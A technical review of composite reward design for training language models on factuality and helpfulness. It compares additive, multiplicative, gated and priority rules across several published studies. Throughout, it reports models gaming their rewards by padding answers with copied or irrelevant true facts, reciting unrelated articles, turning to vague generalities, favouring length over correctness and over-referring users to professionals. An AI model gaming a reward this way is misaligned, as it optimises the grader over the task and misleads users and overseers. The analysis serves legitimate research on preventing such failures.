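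Without the relevance grader, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers, which grew by 76%. This resembles the padding in Meta's ablation, except that here the safe facts came from the passages instead of the model's memory. Without the factuality grader, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Removing the completeness grader had the mildest effect. The answers were concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information.

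Lowering only the relevance weight had a similar effect. As it fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, average length on the test set rose from 75 to 99 to 110. Factuality rose from 0.760 to 0.860, while relevance fell from 0.637 to 0.425. Wu and colleagues explain that the relevance grader discourages background information, and that background copied from a passage is usually true. During training with all three rewards, the relevance score rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness score fell and then rose, until the scores settled.

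Most of these scores come from the graders used in training, so they partly reflect how well the model learned to write text those graders score highly. The relevance grader classified only 69.6% of clauses correctly and was unreliable at judging whether background information was relevant. The factuality grader was right 77.8% of the time and often failed on sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, which may have encouraged the model to copy. But the completeness grader picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, against 57.2% for the single preference model, which suggests that narrow questions are easier to learn than general ones.

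### A reward built by hand

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to find out what a learned reward model values by building a simple reward that would satisfy it. They called this reverse reward engineering. Their reward contains no fact-check against evidence, so it tells us about detail and relevance only. For open-ended questions it is

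R = (words / 100) × (distinct trigrams / all trigrams) × relevance,

where a trigram is a run of three words, and relevance is the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer. The middle factor falls when the answer repeats itself. For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films a series has, they dropped the length factor and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types.

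They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for up to 5,000 steps, adding features to the reward one at a time. Every 500 steps, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the gold standard, scored the Llama model's answers to 805 prompts. When length was the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the proxy reward kept rising. Penalising repetition made the fall smaller. Adding relevance prevented the steep drop, and treating the two question types differently gave the most consistent rise. Relevance alone failed in much the same way as length alone.

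Kim and Seo point out that an earlier study found length to be an effective reward, but trained for at most 400 steps. A run that short would have ended before the decline. Meta's single pass through 4,000 questions may also have been too short to show a decline.

The formula can also reward padding. Doubling an answer's length doubles the first factor, so the extra text raises the reward unless the product of the other two factors falls by at least half. The gold standard was another learned model, which might have the same bias toward long answers, so high scores from it don't rule out padding.

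### One error and the reward is zero

The University of Washington reward is much simpler. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, describe a binary retrieval-augmented reward (the lead author is a different Chen from Meta's):

R = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against up to eight passages from web pages collected in advance. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, it can check answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore, depending on their length. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a model game the reward by changing its style or adding safe statements to raise its percentage score. Under their method, an answer with one detectable error loses the reward, however many safe statements it contains.

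Adding a claim that is certain to pass always helps under Meta's reward. Under the binary reward, adding a claim can't help an answer that already passes, and a doubtful claim can make it fail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with five claims earns the binary reward 77% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with twenty 36%. "I don't know" always earns the binary reward, whereas a refusal scores zero on Meta's fact-check.

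The reward therefore does not favour detail. The KL penalty has to keep the answers detailed, by holding the model close to the longer answers it gave before training. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that when this penalty was too weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, the model earned reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the coefficient stopped this. That test presumably used the 4-billion-parameter model, since the main run on the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001.

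In the main run on Qwen3-8B, the model became more selective without becoming less informative. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of incorrect claims, averaged over biographies and a second set of long answers, fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short questions from the PopQA dataset, the model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

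The comparison runs on Qwen3-8B also help with questions that Meta's ablation left open. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge's rating only | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9 |

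Meta did not train a model with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Here, that reward increased the share of incorrect claims and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale.

The VeriScore row shows the same damage as Meta's precision-only run. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore added correct but irrelevant facts and replaced details with trivially true generalities. They present this as a comparison with Meta's method, but describe the reward only as VeriScore and mention no detail or relevance term. The result therefore confirms that precision alone is a poor reward, but provides little evidence on whether a judge's term would have prevented the damage.

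The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any benchmark for general ability, including AlpacaEval, so it is less surprising that the binary model kept its AlpacaEval score. The VeriScore model lost 23%, so the rule either didn't apply to it in the same way or took effect only after the score had fallen. The verifier also looks only for contradictions, so it can pass an invented detail that the documents don't mention. When Song and colleagues checked claims by hand, search results seldom contradicted a claim but often didn't settle whether it was true. Full web pages may settle more claims than search snippets do, but they have the same problem.

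Several variants failed too. Rewarding the percentage of claims that weren't contradicted led the model to add facts that were less relevant. When the verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned the style of answer that the verifier rated highly. Converting VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 50% also made the answers less useful, so a binary reward isn't enough by itself, and it also matters that the check is strict and covers the answer as a whole.

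### A checklist of what the model already knows

The Baidu reward is meant to measure recall directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds a checklist of facts for each question before training starts. The base model answers the question eight times, a smaller model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims become the checklist after duplicates and unimportant items are removed. Each question therefore has its own target, whereas VeriScore's recall score uses a constant K. The checklist contains only facts the base model has already stated, so the reward doesn't push the model to guess at facts it never learned.

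During training, a grader marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. The reward is

R = a × recall + b × precision + c × truthfulness + 0.1 × G + L + format,

where a + b + c = 1. Recall is the share of all checklist items that the answer gets right, and precision is the share it gets right among those it mentions. Truthfulness is the average score that a small trained model gives to the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. G comes from a general reward model that represents human preferences, L is a penalty for excessive length, and the last term checks the layout. No step requires a web search during training, and computing the factual scores takes about two seconds when run in parallel.

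Suppose a checklist has 20 items, and an answer gets 12 right, contradicts 2, omits 6 and says nothing else. The weights are those of the main run, a = b = ¼ and c = ½. If only recall and precision counted, attempting a missing item would raise the expected reward whenever the model had at least a 49% chance of being right. Including the truthfulness term raises that threshold to about 66%, if the truthfulness model scores claims by their true probability and the existing claims average 0.8. Meta's precision term would require 80% for the same answer. The Baidu reward therefore allows more risk to gain coverage, but only for facts on the list.

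The published weight tests started from the Qwen2.5-14B base model, which had no instruction training. Precision and recall in the table are for the LongFact benchmark, and the win rates are against the base model.

| Recall weight (a) | Precision weight (b) | Truthfulness weight (c) | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.685 | 0.614 | – | – |
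| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.761 | 0.642 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding only truthfulness gave the highest precision and the lowest win rates, which agrees with the Meta and Washington results. Its effect on detail varied, with recall falling from 0.661 to 0.369 on a third benchmark, LongWiki, but rising slightly on LongFact. Rewarding only the checklist gave high recall but more errors, because that reward doesn't penalise false statements about matters outside the list.

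The truthfulness-only run apparently kept the general preference term, with its weight of 0.1, but the model still became less helpful. In Meta's experiment, a judge's verdict with the same nominal weight raised the win rate by 11 points. The two terms have different scales, so their weights aren't directly comparable, but a small helpfulness term isn't enough by itself to keep a model helpful.

Adding a detail term to the precision reward lowered the win rate in Meta's ablation but raised it in Baidu's experiments. The Baidu researchers started from a distilled reasoning model. When they trained it with FActScore precision alone, it won only 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact, and when they added the number of claims to the reward, it won 70.3%. The starting models, detail terms and judges all differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain the reversal. For example, the Baidu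 judge may favour longer answers, since every checklist model that won about 95% of the time also had much higher recall.

One row of the published figures gives precision of 0.548, recall of 0.548 and an F1 of 0.578. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't exceed their ordinary average. Either the averages cover different sets of answers or there is an error, so the separate precision and recall figures are safer to use than F1.

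### Checking the reasoning

Meta's fact-check covers only the model's final answer, not what it writes beforehand. *KnowRL* (2025) instead rewards factuality in the reasoning. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes KnowRL's purpose as helping the model recognise the limits of its knowledge. It also mentions a related design, TruthRL, which distinguishes correct answers, false answers and refusals, so that admitting ignorance needn't get the same reward as a mistake.

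Luo and colleagues also use the model's reasoning, but with supervised training instead of a reward. They first measure the precision of each reasoning step with VeriScore, then label steps above a threshold "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the revised answer. The model can still consider a doubtful date while reasoning, but should leave it out of the final answer.

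This raised precision on Qwen3-8B from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. The final answers became 56% to 63% shorter across three Qwen models. Recall fell much less than length did, which suggests that much of the deleted text contained few supported claims. However, the cap on recall would also hide some losses in very detailed answers.

### What happened when another group trained with these rewards

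Each group reports success with its own reward, but their results for detail differ. The table uses Meta's six test sets, the Washington group's biographies and the Baidu group's LongFact results. The Washington group's helpfulness score comes from AlpacaEval.

| Reward and model | Precision | Detail | Judged helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's precision and relevance, Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 68% | 23.5 → 29.0 supported claims | 54.4% win rate |
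| Washington's binary reward, Qwen3-8B | 24% → 54% | 8.8 → 8.6 correct claims | 54.7 → 53.9 |
| Baidu's checklist reward, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 79% → 81% | Recall 0.41 → 0.69 | 97.6% win rate |

The binary reward removed errors without changing the amount of correct information. Baidu's reward mainly added information, with little change in precision on this benchmark. Meta's removed some errors and added some information. The studies used different models, questions and judges, so the table can't show which reward is best.

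Luo and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because they trained the same models with both the three-part reward and the binary one, as baselines for their own method. Their version of the three-part reward uses plain precision, without Meta's added 1 in the denominator. They don't give values for the weights λ and μ, so we can't tell how strongly the reward favoured detail. The table shows the three-part reward's results, averaged over five benchmarks, with GPT-5 doing the fact-checking. F1 is VeriScore's combination of precision and recall.

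| Starting model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 59.5 | 56.4 → 54.4 | 63.2 → 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 68.0 | 62.9 → 63.0 | 67.7 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 59.9 | 55.1 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 65.2 | 60.2 → 60.3 | 79.4 → 78.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 69.2 | 62.7 → 64.9 | 79.9 → 81.1 |

The reward helped both Llama models, but only by increasing the number of true claims. Precision fell on the smaller model and stayed the same on the larger. The Qwen models gained little or nothing because their recall was already high, which left less room to improve in the same way. F1 doesn't measure relevance, and Luo and colleagues did not report how a judge compared these long answers with the originals, so the Llama gains could include padding.

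Precision scores on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, can depend heavily on how precision is measured. Meta measured Llama-3.1-8B's precision at 22.2% before training and 54.8% after. Luo and colleagues measured their starting Llama-3.1-8B at 58.9%, and it fell to 50.1% after training with the three-part reward. The two starting models were not prepared identically, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 37 points. The choice of fact-checker probably accounts for much of it.

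The binary reward did no better in this rerun. Chen, Asai and colleagues had used it to raise Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. Luo and colleagues started from a similar figure, 30.7%, and ended at 29.6%. Both rewards lost most of their published gain in precision, so the rerun's training setup may be partly responsible. A group testing its own method also has less reason to tune competing methods carefully. Amatya and colleagues had also failed to reproduce Meta's gains, with a much shorter run. Neither attempt is close enough to the original to refute it, but no independent group has yet confirmed Meta's large improvement in precision.

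## Should the scores be added, multiplied or all required at once?

Most of the rewards described so far add their component scores. Kim and Seo multiplied theirs, and the University of Washington reward gives credit only if the whole answer passes. This choice determines how much a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers balancing several goals typically fall back on a weighted sum with fixed weights.

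### Five ways to combine two scores

Let a and b be two scores between 0 and 1, such as precision and relevance, and suppose b is the low one.

| Rule | Formula | What a high a can do for a low b |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁a + w₂b | Makes up for any loss in b at a fixed rate, w₂/w₁ |
| Product | a × b | Makes up for a halved b only by doubling; can't make up for b = 0 |
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | Nothing |
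| Gate | a if b reaches a threshold, otherwise 0 | Nothing below the threshold; above it, b no longer matters |
| Strict priority | compare b first, and a only if b is tied | Nothing |

Under a weighted sum, the same rise in a offsets a given drop in b, however low b already is. Under a product, the rise needed gets larger as b gets lower. When b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a has to rise by a quarter to keep the reward the same, but when b falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a has to double.

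Taking the minimum of the two scores gives no credit for improving the higher one, so it only makes sense if the scores use comparable scales. If relevance scores usually run lower than precision scores, the minimum in effect rewards only relevance. Yang and colleagues found a minimum helpful when a grader scores each step of a chain of reasoning. A model can exploit the sum of the step scores, and valuing each step by the lowest score still to come, instead of the total, substantially reduced the problem.

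Meta's reward already contains one gate, since a response with the wrong layout gets −1 regardless of its content. Strict priority is also called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If the higher-priority score, b, is fine-grained, ties are rare and the other score, a, hardly ever affects the result.

### The recited article

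The model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the question is a fair test of Chen and colleagues' reward. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, applies the reward to two invented responses, with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1. The first is a relevant answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, which wins the judge's comparison. The second is a recited article with 100 supported claims out of 100, which loses it.

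| | Relevant answer | Recited article |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term, F/(T + 1) | 0.732 | 0.990 |
| Detail term, λ log(1 + F) | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Judge's term, μJ | 0.100 | 0 |
| **Sum of the three** | **0.866** | **1.036** |
| **Factual terms × J** | **0.766** | **0** |

The sum gives about 0.87 to the answer and 1.04 to the recital, so it doesn't rule out the exploit. The answer would score higher only if μ exceeded about 0.27. Dropping the detail term, as in the headline version of the reward, doesn't help much, because the recital still scores 0.99 and the answer 0.83.

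Gradual padding is a more realistic risk than the recital, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples. A model that has learned to follow instructions will almost never answer a question about a lawyer with an article about something else.

Multiplying the factual terms by the verdict gives 0.77 and 0. The minimum and the gate give the same results here because the verdict is either 0 or 1. The three rules give different results only when the relevance score can fall between 0 and 1. The next table again uses invented scores and adds a third response, which answers the question but pads the answer.

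| Response | Precision | Relevance | Precision + 0.1 × relevance | Product | Minimum | Precision, if relevance ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Padded answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recited article | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The weighted sum puts these answers in the worst possible order. The gate removes the recital but ranks the padded answer above the direct one, because relevance above the threshold adds nothing to the score. The product and the minimum both put the direct answer first, though the product does so by a small margin. Under strict priority, the order depends on which score is compared first, and the recital ranks highest if that score is precision.

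### What a wrong verdict costs

Multiplying the scores lets a mistake by the judge override a high factual score. Suppose four relevant answers have factual scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.30, and the judge wrongly rejects the first.

| Factual score | Verdict | Advantage with the sum (μ = 0.1) | Advantage with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 (wrong) | +0.09 | −0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1 | +0.14 | +0.31 |
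| 0.70 | 1 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| 0.30 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.14 |

If the scores are added, the best answer loses a little of its advantage, but training still reinforces it. If they are multiplied, training suppresses the best answer more strongly than it does the mostly wrong one. Meta's judge has only 8 billion parameters, so it would presumably make mistakes like this often.

Multiplying the scores can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all four responses lose, all four rewards are 0 and so are the advantages. If each response has an even chance of winning, independently of the others, this happens in about 6% of groups. If the chance is one in five, as it might be on hard questions, it happens in 41%. Adding the scores would still rank the four losers by their factual scores, which is useful if they are all honest attempts. But if one of them is the recital, the sum would reinforce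 it.

A softer version multiplies a losing response's factual score by a fraction instead of zero. In the recital example, any fraction below 0.74 puts the relevant answer first. With a fraction of one half, the recital scores 0.52 and the relevant answer scores 0.77. Losing responses in a group also keep half of the differences between their scores, and a wrong verdict removes only half of an answer's score.

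### A sum that behaves like a product

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule that adds the scores but still requires all of them to be good. The rule applies to reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that people prefer response y to response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability.

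The derivation begins by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to some reference response to the same prompt. If the reference scores r_ref, then

P(good) = σ(r − r_ref).

The next step is to say what training should achieve. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues want a model that still writes like the starting model but favours responses that are likely to be good. They express this by multiplying the starting model's probability for each response by P(good)^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. There is a standard result about training with that penalty. If the reward is u, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability by e^(u/β). The two expressions match when e^u = P(good), so the reward should be

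u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This log-sigmoid curve is nearly a straight line for responses well below the reference, where one more point of r adds almost one point of reward. The curve flattens above the reference. Its slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the probability that the response is not good. A response that beats the reference 99% of the time therefore gains only a hundredth as much from a small improvement as it would with the raw score.

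Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the effect of the transformation with two responses, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the responses, and a learned grader probably can't measure it reliably, so most of the tenfold increase would be a response to noise.

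Suppose there are now several qualities, each with its own reward model. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and the response are fixed, the probability that a response is good on every count is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log P(good on all counts) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

Adding the transformed scores is therefore the same as multiplying probabilities. In another of the paper's examples, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one quality and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. The transformed sum favours the balanced response because its chance of being good on both qualities is 81%, about 1.8 times the other's 45%.

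The independence assumption is that, for a given response, knowing the verdict on one quality doesn't help predict the verdict on the other. It doesn't require helpful responses to be harmless in general. The assumption would fail if the graders shared a weakness, such as being swayed by a confident tone. If each approved a response half the time, but always together, the true chance that both approve would be 50%, while the formula gives 25%.

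The logarithm also helps when every response in a group is poor. Suppose four responses have a 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% chance of beating the reference. Their logarithms run from −3.9 to −1.6, which is enough of a spread for training to favor the better responses. But this requires a graded score. Meta's judge outputs only yes or no, and if no counts as zero, its logarithm is minus infinity.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

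Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public preference data, which has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and kept the other half for the alignment stage. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy, using PPO for 20,000 steps at a range of KL penalties. For harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock reply like "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores.

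The first experiments optimised helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. It also reduced two known shortcuts. Models trained on raw helpfulness tended to turn their answers into lists, and models trained on raw harmlessness kept telling people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The improvement required both steps of the transformation. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw reward.

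For the combined test, a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median response on both qualities. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9, which put 0.6 on helpfulness in the PPO runs. The transformed sum won more often, even when the model had barely moved from its starting point and had little opportunity to game the reward. The researchers attribute this early lead mainly to requiring both qualities at once. The lead grew much larger as the model moved further from its starting point and the baseline's performance declined. The transformed sum showed the same advantage when used to pick the best of up to 191 samples without any training.

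The raw sum also tended to produce responses that scored much higher on one quality than on the other, while the transformed sum kept the two closer together. This is strong evidence that the rule behaves as derived. It is less certain that the responses were better overall, because the win criterion requires both qualities, which is exactly what the transformed sum optimises. The larger reward model that decided the wins had also learned from the same preference data as the small ones used in training, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

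### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Tuning the weights can't always fix a weighted sum. Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, with these invented scores.

| Style | Precision | Relevance | Equal-weight average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious generalities | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Confident guesswork | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Balanced answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

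If precision has weight w and relevance has weight 1 − w, the balanced answer always scores 0.5. Cautious generalities score 0.2 + 0.7w and guesswork scores 0.9 − 0.7w. At least one of these is 0.55 or more whatever w is, so the balanced answer never comes first. The highest-scoring style changes from guesswork to cautious generalities as w passes one half.

A graph of precision against relevance shows why. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The highest-scoring answer is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. The balanced answer lies in a dent, below the line that joins the other two, so no choice of weights selects it. A set of points without such dents is called convex, and each worthwhile trade-off in it can be reached with some choice of weights. The product has curved contours and the minimum has bent ones, so both can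 fit into a dent.

A language model can, however, mix styles. If it uses each extreme style for half of its answers, it averages 0.55 on both scores, which is higher than the balanced answer's 0.5. Because mixing fills in the dent, a developer who cares only about averages loses little by using a weighted sum. But each reader gets just one answer, and every answer in this mixture is bad in one way or the other. The product and the minimum avoid this problem only if the training system applies them to each response before averaging. Multiplying a model's average precision by its average relevance would give the mixture 0.30, which is higher than the balanced answer's 0.25.

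Researchers have developed other solutions for reinforcement learning with several objectives, such as training one policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Yang and colleagues say these methods remain largely unexplored for language models.

### Gates and priorities in practice

Gates are common where one goal matters more than another, such as a correct answer over a short one. Weights are unreliable in such cases, as *GDPO* (2026) shows in experiments on mathematical problems with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two rewards, one for correctness and one for staying within a length limit. With equal weights, the model often maximised the easier goal, length, at the expense of correctness. The model did not clearly exceed the limit more often until the length weight fell to 0.25, and even then not in every test. The paper's alternative was a gate that gives the length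 reward only if the answer is correct.

This is milder than the gate in the first table, because a correct but overlong answer still earns its correctness reward. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, write the general form as

R = R_primary + α × R_secondary × [1 if R_primary ≥ τ, otherwise 0],

where τ is the threshold. They object that the gate discards information. Two wrong answers get the same reward even if one is concise and the other rambles for pages.

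Their own method works on advantages. Suppose a wrong answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 and, because it is short, a secondary advantage of +1. Adding them with equal weight gives +0.5, so training reinforces a wrong answer. When the two disagree, the new rule instead shrinks the primary advantage by a factor of

1 − tanh(α|A_secondary| / |A_primary|),

which is always between 0 and 1. Here it gives about −0.02. The secondary score can cancel nearly all of the penalty but can't turn it into a reward. When the two advantages agree, the rule simply adds them.

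They report these averages on six sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B and GRPO. The length column shows how often the model stayed under 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Within length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Sum | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO, the gating baseline | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| Priority-preserving rule | 59.9% | 87.6% |

The sum made the model more concise and slightly less accurate, and the gate was no better. The average gives all six test sets equal weight, although two are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each. On one of those, the new rule scored 23 points higher than the sum, a difference of seven problems.

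Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCUR* that a gate affects only the responses that fail it. Among those that pass, a secondary score can still put a worse response above a better one. If every response is perfect on the primary score, the secondary score alone determines what the model learns. Their method, CONCUR, changes the secondary scores in each group as little as possible so that no response ranks above one with a higher primary score. By default, it also gives every response with a perfect primary score the same secondary score.

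The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward throughout and a gated quality score for writing. Removing the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. CONCUR improved both, from 41.3 to 48.8 for mathematics and from 62.3 to 68.6 for writing. The writing scores come from the judge that the researchers used in training, and the gains were smaller with a second judge from another model family.

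When every answer in a group is correct, CONCUR removes the preference for shorter answers. Leng and colleagues credit this step with most of their gain in mathematics. The rule from Yuan, Diao and colleagues keeps the preference in full, because the primary advantages are all zero and so can't conflict with it. Both papers report large gains in accuracy, but they used different length rewards and starting models, so it isn't clear which approach is better.

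Strict priority also has a drawback, as Leng and colleagues acknowledge, because any difference in the primary score, however small, outranks any difference in the secondary one. This is reasonable when the primary score measures whether the final answer is correct. It would suit factual precision poorly, since a difference between 0.74 and 0.75 may only mean that a web search returned different snippets.

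*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this by checking whether each goal has been met well enough. Several specialist models, each trained for one goal, teach a single student. For each of the student's responses, the method finds the highest-priority goal on which the response falls short, and that goal's specialist provides the correction. The method then removes any part of the correction that works against a higher-priority specialist. With four specialists and a 30-billion-parameter model, the student kept about 90% of the gains in both accuracy and sound reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method.

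### Rules that developers have documented

Developers seldom publish the formula that combines their rewards. OpenAI did so for the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for safety-related prompts as

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the content policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline violations fall in between. Their reasoning is the usual argument for a product. Unsafe content earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless response earns little.

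The definition of h partly solves the problem of groups in which every response scores zero. It counts both direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. So when the model can't safely do what the user asks, it can still earn a reward, and a thoughtful refusal scores higher than a curt one.

The paper describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety constraints, but multiplying the scores lets greater helpfulness make up for a violation unless the safety score, s, is 0. In an invented example, a fully compliant response (s = 1) with a helpfulness score, h, of 0.6 scores 0.60, while a response with h = 0.9 and a borderline violation (s = 0.7) scores 0.63. A gate that required full compliance would prevent this, but it would treat a borderline violation like a severe one.

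OpenAI compared this training with its older method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse. In a controlled experiment, two models similar to o4-mini differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, against 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%.

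The new method also changed the supervised stage, where the model learned to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. The older method didn't add helpfulness and safety scores. The results therefore support the new method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them.

The evidence for other developers is second-hand. The OpenAI paper contrasts its formula with Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, without an explicit composite score. Yuan, Diao and colleagues cite Microsoft AI's 2026 report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as an example of gating, and Leng and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Kimi team for the same design.

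## How are the weights chosen, and can a score be capped before it misleads?

Developers usually choose weights by trying several settings and keeping the one that works best. Chen and colleagues, for example, tried three values of λ and two of μ. The chosen weights stay the same throughout training, even though a score that is a good guide to quality early on can become a poor one. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed giving each score a target instead. The algorithm adjusts each weight during training so that the score reaches its target but doesn't go far past it. This worked in a small experiment on dialogue, but less well when another group tried it with larger models.

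### Why fixed weights are hard to choose

A weight's effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. If both have the same weight, correctness can change the total reward by up to six times as much as format can. Putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 only partly solves this, because a score's influence depends on how much it varies between responses. A score that falls between 0.70 and 0.75 for nearly every response has little effect on training, even if it could range from 0 to 1.

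These differences also change as the model learns. In the tool-calling experiment, correctness rose sharply and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format score stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped improving. Weights that suit step 10 may therefore be wrong by step 40. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, also found that some objectives level off early but still take up the same share of the training effort.

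Over-optimisation makes the weights harder to choose. Suppose raising one score improves the answers for the first 1,000 steps, and raising another improves them for 3,000. Stopping at 1,000 steps gives up some of the benefit of the second score, but continuing to 3,000 over-optimises the first. The best fixed weights therefore depend on how long training will run. The total reward can keep rising after one of its components has stopped being useful, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

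### Finding where a score stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the score above which further increases in a component lower true quality. This point corresponds to the peak of the over-optimisation curve, but is measured on the component's own scale instead of as a distance from the starting model. They believed theirs was the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards.

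They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next reply. There were about 35,000 training examples and two component rewards:

- METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the reply in the original conversation, and gives credit for synonyms.
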